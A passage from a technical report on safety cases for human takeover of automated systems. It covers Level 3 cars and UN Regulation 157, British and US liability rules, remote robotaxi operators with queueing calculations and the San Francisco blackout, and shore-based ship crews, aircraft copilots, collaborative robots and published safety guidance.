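Takeover results depend heavily on who takes part in the trials and how many people do. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a proposed explanation of the rules calls for test users who resemble the people expected to use the system, not just engineers, and encourages manufacturers to justify the number of participants with calculations. A second proposal, on tests of the fallback response, removed its references to user numbers and statistical methods. The guidance creates no new obligations, and a developer could follow it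 and still have far fewer than the about 3,000 takeovers needed to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

### Responsibility in Britain and the United States

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers legal responsibility as well as engineering. Under the Act, a person who could drive but has engaged an authorised self-driving feature is the "user-in-charge". The car can issue a "transition demand" for that person to take control by the end of a "transition period", which begins with the demand. The definition doesn't specify how long the period lasts.

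While the feature is engaged, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives, and the company behind the system is responsible instead. JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* describes exceptions to this immunity, including acts after the transition period has ended. A driver who has just taken over also has some protection from the consequences of the automation's earlier driving, if their own conduct meets the standard of a careful and competent driver.

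When the transition period ends, legal responsibility can pass to someone who is still asleep. A safety case therefore has to treat legal responsibility and control of the vehicle separately, and a developer should not describe a takeover as complete just because the legal deadline has passed.

Much of this framework still needs secondary legislation. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* reports that ministers laid rules on marketing terms before Parliament on 7 July 2026. The government is still at an earlier stage on handovers. The Department for Transport's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, has a section on transition demands, and Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* notes that the ideas in the call for evidence include a minimum time for the driver to respond.

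The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 that will run for at least a year, and GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and human-machine interfaces among the possible chapters. The UN forum also adopted a parallel technical regulation that countries can write into their own law, including countries like the United States where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, emphasises that the regulation uses safety cases instead of a single performance threshold. Until American regulators adopt something similar, this process gives manufacturers no federal equivalent of the 10-second rule.

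### Why Level 3 cars are disappearing from showrooms

As these rules expanded, manufacturers stopped offering the two best-known Level 3 systems in new models. BMW introduced Personal Pilot L3 in March 2024 as a €6,000 option for the 7 Series, usable on motorways at up to 60 km/h, and left it out of the revised car in spring 2026. According to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, BMW cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand. Joachim Post, BMW's head of development, said demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable (S&P Global, 2026).

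Mercedes-Benz has dropped Drive Pilot from the revised S-Class. Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that the system could drive at up to 95 km/h in Germany and was the only eyes-off system for private cars in the United States. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* cites costs, limited usability and changes among suppliers. Mercedes representatives told WardsAuto that the company is working on a later Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph).

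Stellantis, another large car group, shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025. The retreat is not universal, as Volkswagen's Level 3 tests in China show.

None of these companies cited dangerous takeovers as the reason, but handovers did make the product less appealing. S&P Global writes that BMW's system had limited use and deactivated regularly, which disappointed customers. A narrow ODD is easier to defend in a safety case, but the car reaches its limits more often, and each time the driver has to stop doing what they bought the system for, such as reading e-mail.

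### A safety case with two ways to succeed

With an automatic fallback, the developer can argue that either the driver takes over or the car stops. That makes it much less important to prove that every driver will wake up or look up in time.

The safety argument still depends on how drivers respond, because under Regulation 157 a successful override switches off the system, including the planned stop. A driver who brakes, grips the wheel and then steers into the next lane without looking loses the protection that a sleeping driver would have kept.

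One of the autumn 2026 proposals would narrow this gap. The car would reduce its control gradually as the driver took over, and could take full control again if the driver was not controlling it safely. This could help with the unsteady steering that follows many takeovers. But the car would have to distinguish a mistake from a justified swerve around something its sensors had missed, and the driver would have to understand who was in control at each moment. Developers would have to test both before counting this arrangement as a second safeguard.

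### When stopping creates the hazard

Regulation 157 requires the car to stop where the risk is lowest under the circumstances. This may be a hard shoulder, but if the car cannot reach one, it stops in its own lane. Even a car that can change lanes may have to stop in its own because of traffic, a sensor failure or having nowhere to go.

A Level 3 car that stops in a live lane because the person has not responded can be hit from behind, as a stationary car was hit by a Ford in the San Antonio crash. Cruise control that does not slow for stopped vehicles at motorway speeds will not prevent such a collision, and hazard lights help only if the drivers behind are looking.

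How much risk a stop adds depends on what would have happened in an ordinary car. If the driver has had a heart attack, a controlled stop is far better than a car with nobody steering. But if the driver was only slow to put down a tablet, the stop adds risk, because an alert driver in an ordinary car would have passed the roadworks without stopping. A safety case should count both kinds of stop. The illustrative fleet described earlier would make about 13,000 stops a year if drivers missed 2.2% of its 600,000 annual requests. If one stop in 1,000 led to a serious crash, the fleet would have about 13 such crashes a year, even with the safeguard working as designed.

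Real-world data on unsafe stops may be slow to arrive. SAE International pointed out in April 2026 that the draft of the new UN rules did not require manufacturers to report conflicts with other traffic on the way to a mitigated risk condition, or to report a stop in an unsafe place as a failure to reach that condition. SAE also observed that the regulation does not define an unsafe stop location (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The working group later agreed to study collisions that the choice of stopping place may have contributed to. Until reporting improves, developers need to collect these cases themselves, including near misses.

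### Should manufacturers skip Level 3?

The case for skipping Level 3 starts with whether the car can always stop safely by itself. If it can, it meets the main condition for Level 4, and the takeover becomes a convenience that also exposes the car to human mistakes. If it cannot, its safety sometimes depends on a person whom the manufacturer has encouraged to stop paying attention. The TechInsights analyst's note *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) judges that BMW had "managed rather than solved" the handover problem.

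In practice, though, manufacturers that abandon Level 3 are moving to systems that the driver must supervise constantly, rather than selling private buyers Level 4 cars. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that BMW will concentrate on "Level 2+", and Mercedes is turning to a similar system while it tests driverless taxis. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* objects that the driver remains fully responsible and may have to intervene in a split second after monitoring the car for a long time. ETSC's *Briefing* points out that drivers can also look ahead while thinking about something else.

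This comparison is the best defence of Level 3. A Level 3 driver normally gets a warning and at least 10 seconds before the car begins to stop, and does not have to notice the machine's errors in the meantime. Regulation 157 also requires the car to stop for a stationary vehicle at any speed the system operates at, which the Ford in San Antonio was not designed to do. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving* promoted the company's system at launch as an improvement in both comfort and safety. The safety claim is plausible if the comparison is with hands-free Level 2, but it still needs evidence from cars in use, and the withdrawals will mean less of that evidence.

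The defence is most convincing at low speed. In a traffic jam, a car travelling at 60 km/h can stop quickly, and the vehicles behind it are probably slow too. At 130 km/h it needs more than four times the distance to stop, and stopping in its own lane is much more dangerous. A developer of a faster Level 3 system therefore needs better evidence about where the car will be able to stop, and could reasonably restrict the system to stretches of motorway with a usable hard shoulder. That would bring the safety argument closer to Level 4, but it would also shrink the ODD and require more planned takeovers.

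## What changes when the operator is remote or has several machines?

A Level 4 car has to be able to stop safely by itself, but companies that run driverless fleets still employ remote operators to help when the software's confidence is low. These operators work in operations centres, sometimes on another continent, and may help one robotaxi for a few seconds before turning to the next. A safety case for such a fleet has to cover the operator's limited view, network delays and the chance that every operator is busy.

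A remote operator has to rebuild the scene from screens, whereas the driver of a Level 3 car feels it brake, hears sirens and can glance over a shoulder. In *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, a doctoral thesis on uncrewed ships, Lynch (2025) expects operators ashore to depend more on their technology because they lack the physical cues they would have on board. If a camera image freezes, the operator may mistake it for the current scene.

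### Remote driving and remote advice

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* separates two jobs. A remote driver does some or all of the driving in real time. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information, advice or new goals, and can alert it to the need for a safe stop, but does not drive. Only remote driving involves a takeover. With remote advice the vehicle keeps control throughout, so the safety case needs different claims:

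| | Remote driving | Remote advice |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about the person | Sees the scene and steers or brakes in time over the network | Gives a correct answer |
| Claim about the vehicle | Stops safely if the connection fails | Is safe while it waits, and rejects dangerous advice |
| Delays that matter most | Network delay and the operator's reaction | The wait for a free operator and the time to answer |

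*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American companies, cites research suggesting that a network delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travels 9 metres in that time at 67 mph, but only 1.3 metres at 10 mph.

In their letters to Markey, the companies describe how they limit the operator's role. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that remote staff at Aurora, a driverless truck company, cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck. If nobody answers a request, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. According to Tesla's letter, its operators normally only give advice, but as a last resort they can drive a stationary car away at up to 10 mph. This takeover is much easier to defend than one on a motorway, because the car has already stopped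 and the operator need not hurry.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. By February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that the company temporarily restricted freeway operations in November, so the tool currently has less use.

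### When the advice is wrong

A vehicle may still act on a remote assistant's dangerous advice, although all seven companies assured Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore it. In January 2026, according to NTSB, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Several cars with human drivers did the same, and nobody crashed.

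A car can reject a path suggested by a remote assistant if its own sensors detect a cyclist in the way. When the car sends the assistant a question because its software is uncertain, it has much less basis for rejecting the answer. A safety case therefore needs an error probability for such answers, even if the assistant never steers the car.

Remote staff are better placed to help when there is no hurry. NTSB describes another crash, in which a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph had only moments to react. It braked but hit a student, who reported minor injuries. A remote assistant, who had time to think, called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

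Network latency is a small part of the delay in getting remote advice, while a shortage of operators can add minutes. Waymo's median one-way latency is about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from abroad. Markey's office criticises the difference, but also notes that no research or federal standard has established what latency would make remote advice dangerous. Waymo says a request and its answer take "a matter of seconds" on average, so an extra tenth of a second matters little to a stationary car.

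### Twenty vehicles and two operators

Suppose one operator supports twenty vehicles. Each vehicle requests help once every two hours on average, and each request takes three minutes to handle. The operator then gets ten requests an hour and is busy half the time. If requests arrive at random, half of them have to wait.

Telephone engineers worked out a formula for sharing such work among several operators. It assumes that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long. For two operators it reduces to:

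P(wait) = a² ÷ (2 + a)

Here *a* is the number of hours of work that arrive each hour, which is 0.5. The answer is 0.25 ÷ 2.5, or 10%.

| | One operator | Two operators |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that have to wait | 50% | 10% |
| Average wait across all requests | 3 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Requests that wait more than 5 minutes | 22% | 0.8% |

The second operator cuts the average wait by a factor of fifteen. That may be short enough for parked vehicles that need advice, but not for a takeover at speed. The driver of the motorway car had only 3 seconds to spare, so a car with an equally fast remote driver could wait no more than 3 seconds in the queue. With two operators for twenty cars, almost one takeover in ten would fail even if the operators never made a mistake. A vehicle that relies on remote takeovers within seconds needs an operator who is free whenever it is driving.

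The calculation also assumes that the vehicles request help independently, but a storm affects many vehicles at once. If all twenty request help at the same moment, the two operators need about half an hour to handle them, and the last vehicle waits about 27 minutes for an operator. Twenty operators could respond to all of them immediately, but on an ordinary day each would be busy only 2.5% of the time, which is expensive and leaves them little practice.

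A long storm is worse because vehicles need help repeatedly. If each vehicle needs help again after every 15 minutes of driving, and two operators can handle 40 requests an hour, about half the fleet is stopped at any moment. If the scenes are also harder to understand and each request takes six minutes, about three quarters of the fleet is stopped. Stopped vehicles may then block others, which creates more requests. During a network fault, adding operators doesn't help because none of them can connect to the vehicles.

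### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog that delayed the answers. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars coped at first, but that requests increasingly overloaded the system as cars met more dark junctions by evening.

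The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. SFCTA, the county transport authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at a substation. SFCTA also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops, since one car can stop several times.

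Koopman, who had warned in 2024 that a power cut could affect hundreds of cars at once, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests that such a failure could involve a poor system for ranking and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators may have needed to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car separately.

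Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a traffic lane has reached a safe state. If it pauses where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 arguably describes it better than Level 4. A safety case that claims a vehicle is safe while it waits has to cover an ambulance stuck behind it as well as the passengers inside.

### How many people are enough?

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The ratio alone does not show whether that is enough. If each request took 30 seconds and any assistant could handle it, 70 people could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or 2.8 per vehicle. That would be plenty if cars rarely needed help, but a car that requested confirmation at a dark traffic signal every ten minutes would need six answers an hour. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their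 remote staff step in, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures.

The companies could have far better evidence about their staff than car makers have about drivers. Waymo, according to its letter, logs every interaction. A large fleet might quickly collect the 3,000 or so correct answers in a row needed to support an error rate below 1 in 1,000. Somebody would have to check each answer against the recording, and the sample would have to include nights, storms and newly trained staff. Working conditions also differ between companies, so an error rate from one centre may not hold at another. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work under eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

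California's rules, updated in April 2026, require the safety case for driverless vehicles to describe response times for remote assistance, the average and maximum latencies, and the tests that show operations can tolerate those latencies. Companies must also explain how they decide how many assistants to have available, and the California DMV extends that duty to commercial services. These provisions set no minimum number of staff and no limit on how long a vehicle may wait for help. Since July 2026, however, the rules have required remote staff to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds.

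Companies must now also report "vehicle immobilization", including how long the vehicle stood still and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. But the definition covers only vehicles that somebody has to retrieve or drive away. A robotaxi that blocks a lane for 20 minutes, receives an answer and drives off would not seem to count. Many of the 1,593 stops in San Francisco might therefore not be reported as immobilizations, although they are the best evidence of how long vehicles wait. Other states are also adding rules. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas will require licences and emergency response plans.

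### Ships with a crew on shore

A ship usually gives its operator more time than a car does. Two ships six nautical miles apart, approaching head-on at 12 knots each, meet in 15 minutes. Operators have much less time in confined water. A ship doing 10 knots towards a bank 300 metres away reaches it in under a minute, which is little time for somebody on shore to notice an alarm, study the charts and radar, and act.

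Stopping is also a less reliable safe state at sea. A ship without propulsion drifts with the wind and current, and an anchor holds only where the water is shallow enough. Drifting may be acceptable for hours in open water, but near rocks it may lead to an accident. The safety case therefore needs a different response for each part of the voyage, and has to show that the ship can carry it out after losing contact with the shore. The York guidance gives the example of a ship that hands over control whenever a channel narrows, and this handover would be even harder with the crew ashore.

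In her thesis, Lynch studied what shore operators will need, while most of these control centres do not yet exist. She broke an environmental survey mission into tasks and used a standard method to predict errors that the control centre's design might cause. She also developed design and training principles on topics such as what operators expect of the automation and how they recover a ship after a fault. She treats the operator mainly as a supervisor who monitors the automation and the transfers of control, a job people are known to do poorly. The predicted errors are useful for designing a control room, but a safety case would also need evidence of how often trained operators make them.

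International rules are still at an early stage. In June 2025, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) agreed on a timetable for adopting a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026 and bringing a mandatory code into force in January 2032. Until then, much depends on the national authorities that approve each ship.

### A pilot who always answers

In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) formally modelled a pilot as one component of an aircraft. The pilot works with a software copilot in urban air mobility, meaning short flights over cities. Tall buildings can make GPS unreliable, so the copilot compares the GPS position with those from a laser sensor and an inertial sensor. If the GPS position does not match, the copilot warns the pilot, and the aircraft switches to another sensor only if the pilot agrees.

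The model includes a "requirement" that the pilot respond to every such warning on the next step. Given that requirement, software proved several properties of the team. One is that the aircraft uses an unreliable sensor only if the pilot disagreed with the warning, the sensor has just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available a step earlier.

This property fails when the pilot does not respond. The aircraft keeps using the faulty GPS because nobody has agreed to a change, yet none of the three explanations applies. The proof is sound, but it assumes the pilot never misses a warning. The model's steps also have no fixed length in seconds, so it cannot show whether a pilot has two seconds or twenty to answer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left late and missing answers to future work. They acknowledge that engineers cannot place requirements on a person in the usual sense, and suggest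 checking the expected behaviour with human operators in a simulator.

The model has no separate safe state for when the pilot doesn't answer, and an aircraft in flight can't stop and wait. A designer could have the system switch sensors automatically after a few seconds without an answer. That would protect against the pilot being too overloaded to respond, but it would also weaken the study's principle that the pilot always has the final decision.

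The work was still useful for finding mistakes on the machine's side. The software copilot missed the pilot's agreement or disagreement because another program was handling those responses, and it could recommend a sensor without checking whether it was reliable. It also repeated commands that were slow to take effect. A remote connection would make such delays longer.

### A robot within arm's reach

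A robot that shares a workbench with a person may have less than half a second to prevent an injury, which is too little time for a person to take over. The robot therefore usually reaches a safe state by slowing down or stopping without waiting for anyone to respond. Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues designed a controller of this kind for a factory cell with a robot arm and a welding machine. It detects hazards, moves the cell into a safe state and, in some circumstances, lets work resume. They verified the controller mathematically and tested it on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the cell.

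The important assumption here is how fast a person approaches, which ISO's guidance for collaborative robots sets at 1.6 metres a second unless the system measures it. If the sensors need 0.1 seconds to detect somebody and an arm moving at 1 metre a second then takes 0.3 seconds to stop, the person covers 0.64 metres in that time and the arm about 0.25. The robot must therefore start to react when they are at least 0.89 metres apart, plus an allowance for sensor error. For somebody running at 3 metres a second, the distance would be 1.45 metres plus the allowance. Engineers can measure all of these quantities, so a claim based on them is much easier to support than one about a driver's attention.

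The safety case depends on people again when the robot restarts. A worker who presses the reset button may not see a colleague behind the machine, so the safety case has to show that the sensors cover that space or that the worker can see it from the button. Stopping the robot can also cause harm if its arm has already trapped someone.

Stopping some clinical devices is hazardous. If an infusion pump stops delivering a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure, the patient could deteriorate within minutes. Continuing at the last dose may be safer for a while, but the dose could become wrong as the patient's condition changes. The safety case then depends on a nurse arriving in time. A nurse with several patients is in much the same position as a remote operator with several vehicles, and a power failure could set off all the patients' alarms at once.

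## What do the published bodies of knowledge ask for?

Regulation 157 sets a minimum wait before a car may start its minimum risk manoeuvre, but it does not explain how to argue that the driver is ready, and it does not apply to ships, robots or infusion pumps. For that argument, developers can turn to voluntary guidance, including bodies of knowledge, which set out what a safety case for an autonomous system should show. Most of this guidance covers people who take over from machines, but little of it deals with how often they have to succeed.

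### Three entries out of 67

AAIP introduced its body of knowledge in June 2018 and published the full structure in July 2019. Both documents are still available from the University of York's online index, *Body of Knowledge*. The structure has four areas: defining what the system must do, building it to do that, controlling departures from the required behaviour, and gaining approval for operation. These areas contained 67 entries by April 2020, when the first practical guidance went online, according to the University of York's *Practical guidance available in the AAIP Body of Knowledge* (2020). An entry typically states an objective, describes the context and links to guidance on meeting the objective.

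Handover comes up mainly in three entries, each in a different area:

- Entry 1.2.1, under required behaviour, covers interactions between people and the machine.
- Entry 2.6.2, under implementation, concerns changes during operation. It warns that handing back control is safe after some changes and unsafe after others.
- Entry 3.1.8, under deviations, concerns the ways in which those interactions can go wrong.

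Under the two objectives of Entry 1.2.1, developers must identify how interactions between people and the machine could cause hazards and what training those people need. The entry describes handover as "a particular concern" because of the situation awareness it might require.

A developer could meet both objectives with a thorough list of hazards and a training syllabus, without testing any drivers. Entry 2.1 covers verification of the whole system, but 1.2.1 does not require the developer to include hazards such as "the driver changes lanes without looking" in that verification and measure how often they happen.

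Entry 2.6.2 notes that the risk of handing over to the driver depends on what has changed, which a hazard list can easily miss. If a car on a motorway is notified that an exit ten minutes ahead is closed, the driver has time to put the tablet away. If a camera fails in the middle of a bend, handing over may be more dangerous than continuing on the remaining sensors. A safety case that treats handover as a single response to every change would hide this difference.

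### What fills the entries

By July 2026 the University of York index listed eight pieces of guidance for entry 1.2.1. Two are about cars, including one from the driver-attention project Safe-SCAD, and two are about healthcare. The others cover manufacturing, collaborative robots, social care and aviation. None of the eight covers shipping, although York has maritime guidance on what a machine needs to understand about its surroundings. The index lists nothing for entries 2.6.2 or 3.1.8.

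The other piece on cars is the review by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf. Their most useful demand, which comes before any discussion of takeover times, is that developers find out whether people can actually behave in the way safety depends on.

They also describe handover problems that a trial of one car would miss. A driver used to extensive automation may rent a simpler car and, from habit, rely on automation it does not have. Some truck drivers have used a Level 2 system as though it were Level 3, and their attention lapsed. Drivers' behaviour also changes as they get used to automation, so a model of the driver built into the car can go out of date.

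The guidance covers research findings better than method. It has no section on training, though training is half of entry 1.2.1's subject. Its only figure for takeover time is the 8 to 10 seconds from Melcher's quiz experiment, so a developer who cited York's body of knowledge for that range in a safety case would be relying on one small simulator study.

### How much can a developer ask of a person?

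Another British group, the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), published version 3 of *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153B). The document sorts its objectives into three levels: the computation, the architecture around it, and the "platform", such as a whole car. Four of the platform objectives concern people. The demands on them should be reasonable, their interfaces suitable and their training appropriate, and the platform should be protected against people who mean to cause harm.

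Takeover appears as an example under the first of these. The Club's working group writes that "a system cannot be made safe by asking people to perform unreasonable actions". What is reasonable depends on who has to act, so a task for any member of the public should be less demanding than one for selected, trained and certified staff.

This makes goal H4 in the motorway argument harder to support. An airline might reasonably train its pilots to take over within 12 seconds, but a car maker would have to show that the same demand is suitable for a tired 70-year-old who borrowed the car.

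However, the objective has no threshold. The Club expects developers to describe and justify how they have interpreted words such as "appropriate" and "suitable", and they need to do the same for "reasonable". The Club suggests that general information on human performance may help, but this could mislead, because the 2.72-second average from Zhang's meta-analysis would make almost any demand look reasonable.

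A related objective covers the information the machine gives people. When time is short, a brief, simple explanation may be more useful than a detailed one. The explanation may also have to overcome the person's initial belief about what to do. For the motorway car, "Lane closed, move left" would probably help a driver more than a diagram of what the sensors detected.

### Ready, watching and still not acting

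ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025), numbered ISO/TS 5283-1, looks more closely at what the driver has to bring to an intervention. It defines driver readiness as the driver's current ability to take on some or all of the driving safely. Readiness has three parts:

- **Availability:** the driver is receptive, alert and physically able to act.
- **Engagement:** the driver is doing the part of the driving task that the automation leaves to people, such as watching for hazards.
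- **Intention to intervene:** this covers how the driver decides to step in.

The third part is easy to leave out of a safety case because a camera cannot detect it. ISO cites a test-track study in which 21 of 76 drivers hit an obstacle even though they had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. They said they had not responded because they trusted the car to avoid it. A monitor that tracked gaze and grip would not have flagged them. The 72% avoidance rate corresponds to C3, the worst controllability class.

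ISO is cautious about generalizing from such results because many of the experiments it reviews had no system for managing the driver's attention. Studies of crash records and insurance data have found no effect of Level 2 systems on road safety, good or bad. The test-track result is therefore weak evidence about crash rates on real roads, but it counts strongly against a claim that a driver who is watching will intervene.

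This part of the ISO series covers only Level 2. A Level 3 takeover request should help with intention, since it tells the driver to act, but a driver who grips the wheel after the request may still expect the car to steer around the roadworks.

### Training that falls behind the software

The Safety Critical Systems Club also addresses how long training stays valid, which entry 1.2.1 leaves open. Developers may update autonomous systems much more often than older machines. A single update may not justify new training, even if ten together would.

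Suppose a manufacturer wants fewer false alarms, so it releases ten updates that each make the motorway car wait another 0.3 seconds before issuing a takeover request. No driver would notice any single change, but after the tenth update, requests come 3 seconds later than at launch. That delay uses up the entire margin of a driver who originally had 3 seconds to spare.

The Club suggests two ways to decide when people need retraining. An operator can retrain them at fixed intervals and limit the number and size of changes in between, or it can estimate the combined effect of the changes and retrain them when the total passes a threshold. The Club also warns that a wish to save money, conscious or not, could lead an operator to retrain people less than is safe.

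Both schemes suit a remote operations centre or a shipping company. They are hardly practical for private drivers, so a car maker would do better to apply the limit to the car and retest takeovers once the accumulated changes reach that limit.

The objectives leave out staff competence in general, which the Club regards as a matter for the organisation's own safety management. Competence is much of what a robotaxi fleet's safety case has to establish about its remote operators, so a developer who follows the objectives still needs evidence from elsewhere that those operators can do the job.

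### A standard with nobody at the wheel

UL 4600 is a standard from the American organisation UL for assessing safety cases for autonomous vehicles and similar products. Its first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case built from claims and includes long lists of prompts to help developers avoid missing a topic. The third edition, published in March 2023, extended the scope to autonomous trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

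UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the current edition, assumes in its scope that nobody supervises the driving or is expected to intervene in it. It does consider what people contribute to safety outside normal operation, for example in maintenance. A company whose remote staff free stuck robotaxis could perhaps argue that their work belongs in this category. A Level 3 driver who must take over before roadworks is harder to fit in, because the takeover is part of normal operation.

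Engineers nevertheless recommend the standard for Level 3. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for Levels 3 to 5. It presents UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083, an ISO specification for automated driving, as complementary frameworks that cover what those standards lack.

UL 4600's structure could help a Level 3 developer with the machine's side of the argument. But the developer would be applying it outside its stated assumption that no driver is needed, and would have to write the claims about the driver separately. This is the reverse of Koopman's controllability pitfall, because a safety case written on that assumption could come to depend on a driver without anybody adding the evidence.

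### The documents side by side

York's newest framework is the 2025 BIG argument, short for "balanced, integrated and grounded". Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* explains that it combines three earlier York methods: PRAISE for ethics, SACE for autonomous systems and AMLAS for machine learning. Its treatment of handover therefore starts from Stage 7 of SACE. The ethics component could also be useful, because somebody has to justify giving a driver both a difficult task and the risk of failing at it, and a purely technical argument has no obvious place for that justification.

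| Document | Does handover have its own requirement? | Does it demand numbers? | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| York body of knowledge, entry 1.2.1 | No; it is a named concern within human-machine interaction | No | Identified hazards and training needs | Voluntary |
| SACE | Yes, as part of assessing transitions | No success rate for people | Transition assessment and verification of the strategy | Guidance only |
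| BIG argument | Through SACE | As SACE | A safety case covering ethics, the system and machine learning | Voluntary |
| SCSC-153B | No; takeover is an example of a demand on people | No | Whatever the developer can justify | Voluntary |
| UL 4600, third edition | No; the scope assumes nobody has to intervene in driving | Not for a driver's takeover | A safety case built from claims | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
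| ISO/TS 5283-1 | Driver readiness is the whole subject, but only at Level 2 | No | Considerations for validating driver monitoring | Voluntary; no technical requirements |

SCSC-153B gives no numbers because it has to work for medical diagnosis as well as for cars, and no single success rate could suit both. The drawback is that a developer with 20 successful volunteers and one with 3,000 can both say they have followed the guidance. An assessor has to decide which of them has shown enough.

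ISO/TS 5283-1 comes closest to describing a full set of evidence. It divides validation into four topics: how drivers behave without monitoring and how risky that is, how well monitoring corrects that behaviour, what happens in realistic difficult scenarios, and the effect on safety in the field. This would be a good order for testing Safe-SCAD's alerts on real drivers.

### One takeover, several chapters

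Takeover spans several subjects, so some scattering of the guidance is hard to avoid. This is a problem because a takeover can fail even if each team has done its own part.

In the motorway example, a request that comes 4 seconds late leaves 8 of the planned 12 seconds, which is too little for a driver who needs 9. One team could accept that delay as good sensing performance, while another reports that drivers finish comfortably within 12 seconds. Both teams would have met their objectives, but the car would still hit the roadworks. To prevent this, one claim has to cover the whole sequence, from detecting the roadworks to finishing the manoeuvre, and somebody has to be responsible for that claim.

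A separate chapter on people doesn't guarantee such a claim. L3Pilot's *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022), from an EU-funded research project, devotes more space to people than most guidance does. Its chapter on human-vehicle integration covers awareness of the driving mode, trust, misuse, driver monitoring, controllability, training and differences between users. Another chapter, on safeguarding the automation, covers functional safety and the hazards of a system that works as designed. Controllability is the natural link between the two chapters, because engineers need the results of driver trials to rate hazards. If they don't get those results, they will still assume an alert driver in their ratings.

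The Safety Critical Systems Club compared its objectives with York's entries and found no significant omissions within its intended scope. It sees the groups' different ways of dividing the subject as a strength, because one may overlook a topic that is obvious to the other. This is a fair reason to check a safety case against both.

The comparison also shows how a topic can be missed. The Club matched York's entry 1.2.1 to its objectives on reasonable demands, interfaces and training. It matched entry 3.1.8, on interactions that go wrong, to the same eight objectives it used for every other kind of deviation, including faulty sensing. Only two of the eight are about people, and they concern interfaces and deliberate harm. The objective on reasonable demands is missing, although an unreasonable demand is a likely reason for a driver to fail. York's entry 2.6.2, on when handing back control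 is unsafe, has no row in the comparison. A developer could therefore tick every row without checking whether the driver had enough time. The Club calls the exercise deliberately high-level, so this is more a warning about relying on such tables than a flaw in either document.

### Who uses the guidance?

Named users of the objectives are hard to find. The Club reports that developers have applied them in "a number of projects", which it does not name, and that this led to changes in version 3. It also says that the objectives still have a stronger basis in theory than in practice and that it does not yet consider them "proven through use". A draft leaflet for the 2020 edition, Safety Critical Systems Club's *SCSC Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG)*, mentions safety cases for "various systems" without identifying any.

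UL 4600 has a better-known supporter in Nat Beuse, then head of safety at the Uber group that had run the Tempe test car. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* quotes Beuse, an early member of the panel behind the standard. He said that nobody could design a vehicle from it, but that it forced a company to assemble its safety argument in a structured way. This shows that a developer took part in writing the standard and valued it, but not that the standard improved any particular claim about a safety driver.

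California's rules and the new UN regulation both call for safety cases. Neither makes the York entries or the Club's objectives compulsory, but an assessor judging a claim about remote operators or drivers will need guidance of this kind to compare it with.

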